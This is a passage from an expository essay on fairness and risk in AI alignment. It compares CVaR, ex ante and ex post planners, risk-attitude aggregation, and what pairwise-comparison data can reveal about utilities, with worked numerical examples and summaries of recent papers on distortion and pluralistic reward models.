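| Prospect | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat, Dan | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38, 26 | 32 | 29 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39, 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32, 32 | 29 | 32 |

To find D's ex post score, the planner first scores each outcome. Heads scores 0.75 × 28 + 0.25 × 32 = 29 and tails scores 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 60 = 39. The planner then weights the worse outcome more heavily, which gives 0.75 × 29 + 0.25 × 39 = 31.5. C scores 32 on both heads and tails, so the ex post planner prefers C to D, even though Cat and Dan both prefer D.

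The planner is avoiding a risk that neither person faces. D's social score could be 29 or 39, while C's is certain to be 32. But D gives Cat and Dan each at least as good a chance as C of reaching any given utility, so both would prefer it whatever their attitude to risk. A planner who was cautious about inequality but neutral about chance would also choose D, because its expected score is 34, against 32 for C.

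The ex ante planner respects Cat and Dan's preference for D over C, but prefers E to D, by 32 to 31.5. This is a mistake, because D turns out better however the coin lands. On tails, Cat gets 60 under D and 56 under E, and Dan gets 32 under both. On heads, D gives the two people 32 and 28, while E gives them 32 and 24. Preferring E therefore violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should choose an option that turns out better in every possible outcome of chance.

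Nebel adds that the ex ante planner would rather not know how the coin landed. If the answer were written under a napkin, a planner who looked would choose D in either case. D scores lower than E, so a planner following the rule would refuse to look, even if looking would bring everyone a small benefit. A developer following such a rule could have reason to skip a free pilot study, which is hard to defend.

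Another option is to pool the chance of being each person with the chance of each coin result. The planner then ranks and weights four equally likely positions together: Cat on heads, Dan on heads, Cat on tails and Dan on tails. Nebel argues that a chooser behind the veil would do this, because the chooser cares only about how well they fare and with what probability. An algorithm does something similar if it repeatedly draws one person and one response and then trains on the lowest-scoring fraction of the draws.

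Pooling handles the three prospects above well, since it puts D first. It does worse if we replace D with a prospect F that gives Cat 52 and Dan 24 on heads, and the reverse on tails. With Gini weights, F scores 31 and both C and E score 30, so pooling puts F first. But C has a better distribution than F however the coin lands, and both people prefer E to F. Pooling can therefore make both kinds of mistake, and Nebel thinks this undermines Buchak's use of the veil.

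The underlying cause is that someone unaffected by a choice can change how a rank-weighted rule ranks the options. CVaR shares this feature, as a case with three people and α = 2/3 shows:

| Plan | Heads: Ann, Ben, Cal | Tails: Ann, Ben, Cal | CVaR on heads | CVaR on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 6, 0 | 4, 8, 10 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Second | 4, 8, 0 | 5, 6, 10 | 2 | 5.5 |

Each person has the same chances under both plans. Ann has an even chance of 4 or 5, Ben of 6 or 8, and Cal of 0 or 10. If the second plan gave everyone an extra 0.1, all three would prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk, but its CVaR would still be lower whether the coin landed heads or tails. A developer using CVaR would have to either override all three people's preference or choose the plan certain to have the lower CVaR. Nebel proves that every rule whose rankings can depend on unaffected people faces this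 kind of conflict.

The entropic value can avoid the conflict because it adds up a separate term for each person. Averaging exp(−β × utility) across people and then across outcomes gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. If everyone judges their own gambles by this formula with the same β, a planner who also uses it will respect unanimous preferences and statewise dominance, but this solution depends on everyone having the same attitude to risk.

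### When attitudes differ

*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel, 2022) responds to a dilemma from the philosopher Simon Blessenohl (2020). When people's attitudes to risk differ, it seems a planner must sometimes choose either an option that everyone likes less or one that is sure to turn out worse.

Suppose Ann is cautious and Bob enjoys risk. In Buchak's theory, Ann could weight a benefit with probability p by p², and Bob could weight it by √p. An assistant can help each of them with a dependable method or an ambitious one that works half the time. One plan gives each person the method they prefer, and the other swaps the methods but adds 1 to everyone's utility.

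| Plan | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 5, 10 | 5, 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Swapped, plus 1 each | 11, 6 | 1, 6 | 3.5 | 6 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the matched plan. But on heads the swapped plan gives utilities of 6 and 11 instead of 5 and 10, and on tails it gives 1 and 6 instead of 0 and 5. An impartial planner who looks only at final utilities will find the swapped plan better in both cases.

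This dilemma affects the plain average as much as CVaR. The swapped plan averages 8.5 against 7.5 on heads, and 3.5 against 2.5 on tails. Switching between the average and a more cautious rule therefore doesn't help.

*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024) argues that requiring people to follow expected utility theory doesn't remove the problem either. Someone who follows it can still be cautious about risks to their own well-being, for example by maximising the expected value of its square root. The problem would disappear if every reasonable person had to be neutral about such risks, but Cibinel sees no good argument for requiring this.

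Cibinel replies to Blessenohl that the planner should consider the complaints people could make. If the coin lands on tails under the matched plan, Bob ends up with 0 from a gamble he wanted. Under the swapped plan, Ann ends up with 1 from a gamble she would have refused. Her complaint is stronger than his, although she is slightly better off. If complaints help determine how good an outcome is, the matched plan is no longer sure to turn out worse.

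This solution requires giving up *welfarism*, the view that only people's well-being matters in judging an outcome. Cibinel's 2024 paper shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose one medicine fully cures one of two patients, chosen by chance, and leaves the other ill, for final utilities of 10 and 0. A second medicine partly cures both, for utilities of 5 each. If both patients enjoy risk, they prefer the first medicine. Respecting their preference means ranking the outcome with 10 and 0 above the one with 5 and 5, since an option can't be better overall if it never turns out better. If both patients are cautious, the same reasoning reverses the ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the patients' attitudes to risk, even though their well-being in each outcome is the same in both cases.

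CVaR with a fixed α is a welfarist rule, so whatever α the developer chooses, it ranks 10 and 0 against 5 and 5 the same way for gamblers and for cautious people. It will therefore conflict with the unanimous preference of one of the two populations, unless the developer gives up the link between how good an option is and how it turns out.

Cibinel requires deference to a unanimous preference only when everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and has a reasonable attitude to risk. Real users often don't meet these conditions. Someone who wants an assistant to try a clever shortcut may simply overestimate the chance that it will work. A developer can override preferences that rest on such mistakes without rejecting Cibinel's principle.

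Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber found that a similar conflict arises even with a single person. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) identifies three attractive requirements that no measure of individual well-being can meet together:

- The measure is rational.
- It respects the person's preferences.
- It ignores attitudes to risk when there is no risk.

For a cautious person, a sure 5 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0, while for a gambler it is worse. A sure 5 involves no risk, so it must be equally good for both people, which means the gamble is better for the gambler than for the cautious person. But the gamble ends in either 10 or 0, and each of those results is also equally good for both people. A rational measure should therefore rate the gamble as equally good for both.

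A developer who scores how well an assistant served one user therefore faces the conflict before comparing that user with anyone else. The paper notes that the result matters especially when some people's preferences are unknown, as they usually are to a chatbot's developer.

### Counting attitudes when nothing is at risk

Some philosophers and economists accept that attitudes to risk should affect how a planner ranks outcomes that are certain. They can draw on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, under which society should add up the utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles. Harsanyi treated these utilities as measures of well-being, but on a *risk-prioritarian* reading they measure how much a person's well-being should count, given their attitude to risk. A cautious person's utility rises steeply with well-being when they are badly off and slowly when they are well off, while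 the reverse is true for a risk-taker.

With a suitable choice of scale, this view gives priority to cautious people in bad circumstances and to risk-takers in good ones. If Ann and Bob are both at 2 and a planner can raise one of them to 5, the planner helps Ann. If both are at 6 and the planner can raise one to 9, the planner helps Bob.

A defender can argue that Ann and Bob would both agree to the risk-prioritarian scheme in advance. Suppose the two situations are equally likely. If the planner decides by coin toss in each, both people have equal chances of ending up with 2, 5, 6 or 9. Under the risk-prioritarian scheme, Ann gets 5 or 6 and Bob gets 2 or 9. All three prospects have an expected value of 5.5, but Ann prefers her safer prospect to the coin toss, and Bob prefers his riskier one.

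The agreement depends on the two situations being equally likely. Bob would have little reason to accept the scheme for an assistant that people use mainly in emergencies, because Ann would usually get priority over him. Even when the scheme suits both of them beforehand, Bob may find it hard to accept that he missed out on help because he likes gambling, even though no gamble was involved.

Cibinel argues that this problem is general. A theory that gives up welfarism to respect people's attitudes to risk will either fail to value well-being in at least one important way or give some people's well-being more weight than others' because of those attitudes, even in choices without risk.

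Adding up utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles also requires a common scale, because those choices alone don't show how one person's utility compares with another's. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a scale on which every transfer from a rich person to a poor one is an improvement. The scale also implies that a population with more risk-averse people has lower welfare. A developer who adopted it could record a fall in welfare when more cautious users joined, even if the service gave each person the same benefits as before.

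Utilities inferred from gambles combine a person's welfare with their attitude to risks to that welfare. *Welfare vs. Utility* (Dietrich, 2025) separates the two. According to Dietrich, Harsanyi implicitly assumed that society should be neutral about such risks, which overrules people who aren't. Dietrich's alternative, risk-impartial utilitarianism, gives society the average of people's own risk attitudes. This is the most direct case for deciding how cautious a planner should be by surveying the people it affects.

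### Agents that take risks for their users

Attitudes to risk matter more when an AI system acts for someone instead of only advising them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) examines which attitudes such agents should have. In its example, Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a mediocre one, but the fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and they have a 50% chance of getting in. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre place. An assistant that knew only the chance of a table and how much they liked each restaurant could not tell what each of them would want.

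Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, developers set or tightly limit the attitude to risk, and users choose among the products on offer, much as savers pick from cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios that investment experts have put together.

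The paper lists several designs between full deference to the user's risk attitude and a single fixed attitude for everyone. A developer could have the agent copy the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable, so that a self-driving car wouldn't imitate a reckless driver. Another design starts with a default attitude and moves it partway towards the user's. A third gives the agent one attitude for restaurant bookings and another for large sums of money.

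The choice between a proxy and a tool depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser bets a cautious client's savings on a very risky investment and wins. If the client is cautious only as a way to get good results, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cares about not running such risks, the adviser has wronged them even though the bet paid off. On the second view, an agent should defer to its user.

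Copying a user's risk attitude in every small decision can also defeat the user's larger aims. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a saver who always makes the safe choice will probably retire with much less money. In the hypothetical figures they cite for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one, though the aggressive portfolio also has a larger maximum loss (44.4% against 14%). Someone who is cautious about both each investment and their retirement income has two conflicting attitudes, and a proxy has to choose which to copy.

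Clatterbuck and colleagues deal mainly with an agent that serves one user. If one assistant plans a dinner for Nate and Kate, a proxy can't copy both their risk attitudes. Letting them choose from a menu of assistants doesn't help either, because they still need one restaurant. Investment funds are different because one saver's choice doesn't change other savers' portfolios.

The tool model still works for a shared decision, but it loses much of its justification because the developer can no longer say that users chose the agent's risk attitude for themselves. The developer can still limit unreasonable risks by ruling out plans that neither Nate nor Kate could reasonably accept, but someone has to choose among the remaining plans. Buchak's principle would favour the booking if Kate's caution is reasonable, even if she were dining with ninety-nine people like Nate.

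### Why α is not an average of users' attitudes

A developer could try to measure each user's α and take the average. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a test by the economists Holt and Laury, in which people make ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% to 100% in ten-point steps. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Across the experiments, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and 6% to 15% were risk-seeking.

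If we treat each dollar as one unit of utility, someone who picks the safer lottery six times and then switches behaves as if they were maximising CVaR with an α between about 0.54 and 0.72. A developer could average such figures over a sample of users to summarise how people treat risks to their own money, but could not determine from that average which α to use when aggregating across people.

Nate and Kate's shared dinner shows how attitudes to chance differ from the choice of α across people. Suppose dinner at the fashionable restaurant is worth 10 to each of them, dinner at the mediocre one is worth 4, and missing out is worth 0. They always fare equally well, so the CVaR across people is 10, 4 or 0, depending on the outcome, at every α. Choosing α across people therefore can't settle whether they should take the gamble. If a developer instead chooses between answers whose effects on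 everyone are certain, attitudes to chance are irrelevant, but the choice of α still determines how much some people give up for others.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that someone choosing for a group should use a weighted average of its members' risk functions, with extra weight for the more cautious. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that this can fail to respect people even when they all have the same attitude. Afryea and Beom-seok value money equally and have the same cautious risk function. One of a hundred numbered tickets determines what each receives:

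| Option | Tickets 1–89: Afryea, Beom-seok | Tickets 90–99: Afryea, Beom-seok | Ticket 100: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1m, $0 | $5m, $1m | $0, $1m |
| Second | $1m, $0 | $1m, $5m | $1m, $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer the second option. It gives Afryea one million dollars for certain, instead of an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. It gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million instead of an 11% chance of one million. Many people have this pair of preferences, which economists call the Allais paradox. Whichever ticket comes up, the two options pay out the same amounts and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner who rates final outcomes first and then applies a risk function will therefore rate the two options equally, whichever risk function the planner uses.

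Pettigrew replies that a planner needs to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, not each decision that follows from it. Mogensen finds this unconvincing, because the options tie under every risk function. The planner's appeal to people's shared attitude to risk doesn't explain why they may get the option they both like less.

*Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) shows that a society's risk attitude is hard to define sensibly even if everyone follows expected utility. The paper considers two requirements. Society should become more risk-averse when individuals do, and it should prefer one prospect to another when everyone does. If society also follows expected utility, the only rules that meet both requirements always copy a single person's risk preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

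Suppose society must choose between giving two people incomes of 10 and 0 for certain and tossing a coin that gives both of them 6 or both of them 2. If both people are neutral about risk, adding up their expected incomes gives 10 for the sure option and 8 for the coin, so society avoids the gamble. If both become cautious and value income at its square root, the sure option scores 3.16 and the coin 3.86. Society then takes the gamble even though its members have become more cautious, because the same change has made it more averse to inequality.

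These results also create difficulties for Dietrich's proposal, because averaging people's risk attitudes doesn't ensure that society follows their unanimous preferences. If society applies the average attitude to people's total welfare, it will rate two options as equal whenever their totals are the same in every outcome. Without the bonus of 1, the matched and swapped plans for Ann and Bob have the same totals, so society rates them as equal even though both people prefer the matched plan.

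A developer therefore has to justify separately how much weight to give badly served people and how much to give bad luck. The simplest combination is to use CVaR within each outcome and stay neutral about chance. This never selects a plan that is sure to score worse, but it can reject gambles that everyone wants, and it gives no credit for fair lotteries. Applying CVaR to people's prospects respects unanimous preferences and rewards fair lotteries, but it may favour a plan that is sure to turn out worse and discourage the developer from gathering free information. Judging outcomes partly by people's complaints can avoid both problems if the developer knows each user's attitude to risk and is willing to treat equally badly off people differently because of it.

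These drawbacks are smallest when an assistant answers the same people thousands of times and each person's good and bad luck roughly cancel out. They are largest when one uncertain decision, such as releasing a new model, affects everyone at once.

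## Whether satisfaction can be compared and measured

Every CVaR in the running example depends on the assumption that a 4 means the same level of satisfaction for everyone. Answer B leaves ten people at 4 and answer C leaves everyone at 5, so C looks better for the worst-served tenth. A developer who has only people's choices can't check this assumption, because choices show how much better one answer is than another for the same person, but not how well that person fares overall.

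### Gaps without levels

Bradley–Terry choices depend only on the gap between two utilities. Suppose one of the ten people compares A, B and C thousands of times, and the developer learns that A and C are equally good for this person and that B is worse by 1. Utilities of 5, 4 and 5 fit the answers, but so do 9, 8 and 9, or 1, 0 and 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that even unlimited comparisons from one person fix that person's utilities only up to an added constant.

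The constant makes no difference to which answer has the best average. Adding 4 to the scores of all ten people raises every answer's mean by 0.4:

| Answer | Utility for the 70 | Utility for the 20 | Utility for the 10, plus 4 | New mean | CVaR at α = 0.1, before | CVaR at α = 0.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.9 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 5 | 5 |

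The order of the means stays the same, but the choice at α = 0.1 changes from C to B. C, which was best at every tail level below 0.2, is no longer best at any, even though no one's preference between any two answers has changed.

Subtracting 4 instead gives the ten people scores of 1, 0 and 1 for A, B and C, so they are the worst-served tenth whichever answer the model gives. CVaR at α = 0.1 then depends only on their scores, so it ranks A and C equally and B last. Subtracting a large enough constant from the scores of any group that fills the tail lets that group alone determine the ranking.

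### What each rule has to compare

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions, one of which excludes a dictator. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the problem remains even if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as we can't compare those strengths between people. The solution is to compare people's satisfaction, either by level (Ann is worse off than Bob) or by gain (Ann gains more from option B than Bob loses).

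In 1980 Kevin Roberts worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows, given conditions like Arrow's and equal treatment of everyone. If only gains are comparable, the rule must be the average. If only levels are comparable, the rule must follow whoever occupies one fixed place in the order, and choosing the last place gives maximin. If both are comparable, many more rules become possible, all of the form

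score = mean + g(each person's distance from the mean),

where doubling all the distances doubles g. CVaR has this form. For answer A at α = 0.1, the mean is 7.2 and the correction is −5.2.

| Rule | Needs comparable gains? | Needs comparable levels? | Changes of scale that never alter its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Yes | No | Adding a different constant for each person |
| Maximin | No | Yes | Applying the same increasing function to everyone |
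| CVaR with α between the extremes | Yes | Yes | Using the same constant and the same multiplier for everyone |

Squaring every utility in the example, for instance, leaves C as the maximin choice. But it breaks the tie between B and C under CVaR at α = 0.2, where B now scores 26 and C scores 25.

Averaging still requires a common unit of utility across people. If a developer doubles the scale of the group of twenty, A's mean becomes 7.6 and B's 7.7, so the best average moves from A to B. Bradley–Terry data don't provide a common unit either, because the utilities fitted to them depend on how consistently each person chooses. Suppose Ann and Bob gain equally from B over A, but Ann picks B 95% of the time and Bob, who reads less carefully, picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, so her gain counts three times as much as his. Gölz and colleagues' model avoids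 this problem by assuming that everyone's choices follow utility equally closely.

### Putting people on one scale

A developer can ask for ratings instead of choices, but a five-point scale records levels of satisfaction as well as the gaps between them only if people use the numbers in the same way. The men in Ali and colleagues' study, who gave lower toxicity ratings than the women, may have minded the responses less, or they may have reacted similarly and given milder ratings. A harsh rater who marks everything one point lower doesn't change which answer has the best average. Under CVaR, however, harsh raters are overrepresented in the tail on every prompt, which gives people who realise this a reason to rate harshly.

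Another approach gives everyone a common zero. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes an "outside option" that is worth 0 to every user. In practice this could be a refusal, or the answer the current model gives. The tail would then contain the people who lose most, or gain least, from a change. Suppose A is the current answer. Switching to B lowers satisfaction by 2 for each of the seventy and by 1 for each of the ten, and raises it by 4 for each of the twenty, an average change of −0.7. The average change for C is −2.2. CVaR is never higher than the mean, so B and C score below zero at every α, and A always wins with a score of 0. The twenty people whom A leaves at 2 get no protection, because the baseline counts their bad treatment as 0.

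Normalising each person's range sets their worst available answer to 0 and their best to 1. Answer A then scores 1 for the group of 70, 0 for the group of 20 and 1 for the group of 10. In the same order, B scores 0.5, 1 and 0, and C scores 0, 0.75 and 1. At α = 0.1 all three answers score 0, since each is the worst answer for one of the groups. The method also exaggerates mild preferences, because it treats the one unit at stake for the ten people as equal to the four units at stake for the seventy. The scores also depend on which answers are available, since adding a much worse answer shrinks the differences between the others.

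Minimax regret does not depend on people's absolute levels of utility. A person's regret is the utility of their best available answer minus the utility of the answer they get, so a constant added to all their utilities cancels out.

| Answer | Regret of the 70 | Regret of the 20 | Regret of the 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

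B has the smallest maximum regret, and this would still be true if the developer added 4, or 400, to anyone's scale. A developer can also average regret over the fraction α of people with the most regret. This tail measure doesn't need a common zero either.

The choice between these scales changes the answer about as much as the choice of α does:

| Scale | Best at α = 0.1 | Best at α = 0.25 | Best at α = 0.5 | Best at α = 1 |
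|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | C | B | B | A |
| Change from answer A | A | A | A | A |
| Each person's range from 0 to 1 | All tie | B | A | A |
| Regret | B | B | A | A |

Regret still requires gains to be comparable across people, and it also depends on which answers are available. Suppose the developer adds an answer that gives the ten people 9 and everyone else 0. Nobody would release this answer, but adding it raises the ten people's regret to 5 under B and 4 under A and C, so B now has the largest regret of the original three.

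A more serious problem is that a person has no regret if every available answer serves them terribly. If the aim of attending to the tail is to help people who fare badly, measuring regret can leave out those who fare worst.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, used minimax regret to train language models. Their method first sorts annotators into types without group labels: it estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, trains one policy per type with those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. It then trains a single policy on everyone's comparisons, measures each type's regret relative to that type's own policy, and gives more weight to the types with the most regret in the next round.

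They simulated annotators from national polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret of any type was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO on the pooled data. They calculated regret from the trained models' own probabilities, so these figures show that the optimisation works but don't establish whether respondents in Mexico or Pakistan would be more satisfied.

### One comparison per person

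The remedies based on gaps assume that the developer knows each person's gaps, but the data usually contain only a few comparisons from each person, and sometimes only one.

When a population splits into two equal factions, as in Zhong and colleagues' example, each faction's favourite answer and a compromise answer all win half of their comparisons. Suppose a blunt answer gives one faction 8 and the other 2, a gentle answer does the reverse, and the compromise gives everyone 5. A population that gets 5 from every answer, and so chooses at random, would produce the same comparison data. At α = 0.5, the compromise scores 5 and the blunt answer scores 2 in the divided population, but both score 5 in the indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues use opposed preferences like these to prove that one comparison per person can't identify how preferences are distributed, however many people take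 part.

Pairwise comparisons can also favor the option with lower average utility. Aouad and colleagues consider a population in which 70% of people prefer option 1 by a gap of 1, and 30% prefer the alternative by a larger gap, M. Option 1 lowers average utility by 2.3 if M is 10 and by 29.3 if M is 100. In both cases, it wins about 51% of comparisons and a standard reward model scores it higher. The logistic curve is almost flat at large gaps, so people who would lose 10 and people who would lose 100 both choose the alternative practically every time.

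The same flatness reduces the influence of people with firm views. Aouad and colleagues show that if the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the standard method recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with each person weighted by the variance of their choices. Someone who picks one of two answers 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two or more types of user, no method can learn how responses rank by average utility without some information about the annotators.

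### Asking for more

Asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals much more. In the divided population, blunt and gentle answers would each win about 48% of three-way choices and the compromise about 5%, because few people like the compromise best. In the indifferent population, each would win a third. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics under which one such choice per person, from enough people, is sufficient to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

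The theorem assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as relevance and style, and that the responses people see don't depend on their type. It also assumes that the features vary freely, including around zero, so that people face some choices between nearly identical responses. Even people with intense preferences are unsure about these choices, which lets the developer measure how intense their preferences are.

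The team tested the idea by simulating users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and having each user make one choice. When users chose between two phrases, the trained models predicted the opposed types' preferences correctly 51.5% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When users chose among three phrases, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types labelled reached 71% to 77%. Three-way choices therefore improved predictions for the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between these results and those of the models trained with labels remained.

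Repeating questions also helps distinguish the two populations. If each person in the divided population compared the blunt and gentle answers twice, more than 99% would choose the same one both times, compared with half of the indifferent population. However, people who remember their first choice may repeat it for consistency, which would make indifferent people look decided. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies repeated questions together with abstention, since forcing people to choose can hide that they see no difference. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues add that how long someone takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is.

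Learning each person's preferences separately takes far more data. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, the number of varied comparisons per person has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model, and realistic models have very many parameters. Existing data fall well short. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

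Halpern and colleagues conclude that once richer questions have identified the distribution, a developer can optimise any welfare function directly. For CVaR, this depends on the linear model's assumption that a response whose features are all zero is worth 0 to everyone. No choice can test that assumption, because adding a constant to all of someone's utilities doesn't change which response they choose, even from a set of three. Richer questions do identify the distribution of differences in utility between responses, which is enough for the average and for regret if gains are comparable between people. The utility levels that CVaR requires still have to come from ratings or a convention.

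### Reward models that match the votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that the true distribution cannot be recovered and aim for one that fits the data. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher.

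The method needs several judgements of each pair, but no record of who made them. The team fits a first reward model to the vote shares and a second to the remaining errors, then readjusts the weights and repeats the process. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. The number of models needed to reduce the average squared error to ε is of order 1/ε, regardless of the population's size.

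The team tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, one of which used simulated annotators. Two to four models were enough to match the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model that assigns every vote to one response. That baseline is weak, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split from its score gap. But the models in each set ranked responses differently from one another, so the method captured more than one point of view.

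Computing CVaR across a set of reward models, as if each model were a group of people, can give different results from the same data. Suppose every pair of the blunt, gentle and compromise answers splits 50–50. A set with the rankings "blunt, compromise, gentle" and "gentle, compromise, blunt" is perfectly calibrated, and neither model ranks the compromise last. A set with the rankings "compromise, blunt, gentle" and "gentle, blunt, compromise" is also perfectly calibrated, but neither of its models ranks the blunt answer last. A developer who protected the worst-served model would therefore pick the compromise with the first set and the blunt answer with the second.

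Calibration also constrains only how each model ranks responses, so the sizes of the scores remain arbitrary. The team proves that a developer can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This keeps out extreme views, but it could also remove a small minority that a tail measure is meant to protect.

### How much of the average is lost

Gölz and colleagues measured the damage that limited information does to average utility. They define a method's *distortion* as

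best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve ÷ average utility of the policy that the method learns,

for the population on which the method does worst, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(s × gap), where s measures how closely choices follow utility.

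If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ),

which is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.53 at s = 5 and 5.00 at s = 10. The bend in the logistic curve explains the formula. At s = 5, the curve's slope at a gap of zero is 2.53 times its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1. Per unit of utility, mild preferences can therefore count up to 2.53 times as much as strong ones. The loss grows with s because someone who always picks the better answer gives no hint of how much better it is.

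| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most of order s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without bound |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win, on average, at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. It does not give each response a single score, and its distortion is the lowest possible. RLHF does worst when developers do not choose the two responses in a pair independently of each other.

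*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces RLHF's exponential losses to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the starting model tends to produce. In their analysis, which caps extreme rewards, distortion in a typical case is roughly s × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses. A plain-language summary of the paper concludes that diverse preferences do not usually make RLHF break down, but that conclusion concerns only average usefulness.

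Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator is designed to recover the exact ranking of responses by average utility. Ordinary reward models are fitted to match the size of each majority. The sign estimator uses only which response the majority prefers, and fits scores that put the majority's choice ahead in as many comparisons as possible. This gives the right ranking under the assumption that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for each person who likes a response much less than average, another likes it more than average by the same amount.

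The team tested the method on simulated personas modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The method's rankings disagreed with the population's average preferences in 8% of cases, compared with 12% for the standard method. In the linear version, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons.

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for many matters of taste, but it excludes the case that most worries supporters of CVaR, in which a few people lose heavily and no one else gains as much. In the 70–30 population above, the sign estimator would also choose option 1, because option 1 wins 51% of comparisons.

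### When the target is the tail

The tail has no guarantee like the one for averages, even if everyone's utilities already share a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has ten candidate answers, one of them safe. Everyone values the safe answer at 0.5. Half the population values each of the other nine at 0, and the other half values each of them at 1. The population then splits 50–50 on all 45 possible pairs of answers. Every answer averages 0.5, so any of them is optimal for a developer who wants the best average.

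At α = 0.5, the safe answer scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, but a developer with only one comparison per person cannot tell which answer is safe. Picking at random finds it one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.05. With a hundred candidates, the expected score is 0.005. The loss grows with the number of possible responses, but the bound of about s/2 on the average does not depend on that number.

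Asking better questions solves this particular problem. At s = 5, people choosing among the safe answer and two others would pick the safe one about 45% of the time, enough for it to stand out. A developer who plans to optimise a tail measure therefore has to choose that measure before collecting data, because ordinary comparison datasets don't contain the information it needs.

Naming groups in advance also helps, because the developer can then pool the comparisons of each group's members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) matches Gölz and colleagues' bound for every named group at once by letting the model give different groups different answers. The guarantee covers only the average within each named group, so it doesn't protect a badly served minority within a group or a group that nobody named.

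## Who is in the tail, and who should be

Unlike Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, CVaR also protects groups that nobody named, as long as they are large enough and everyone's utility is on a common scale.

### A floor under every large group

Suppose a policy serves n people, αn is a whole number k, and some group has at least k members. We can rank the whole population and the group's members separately, each from worst served to best served.

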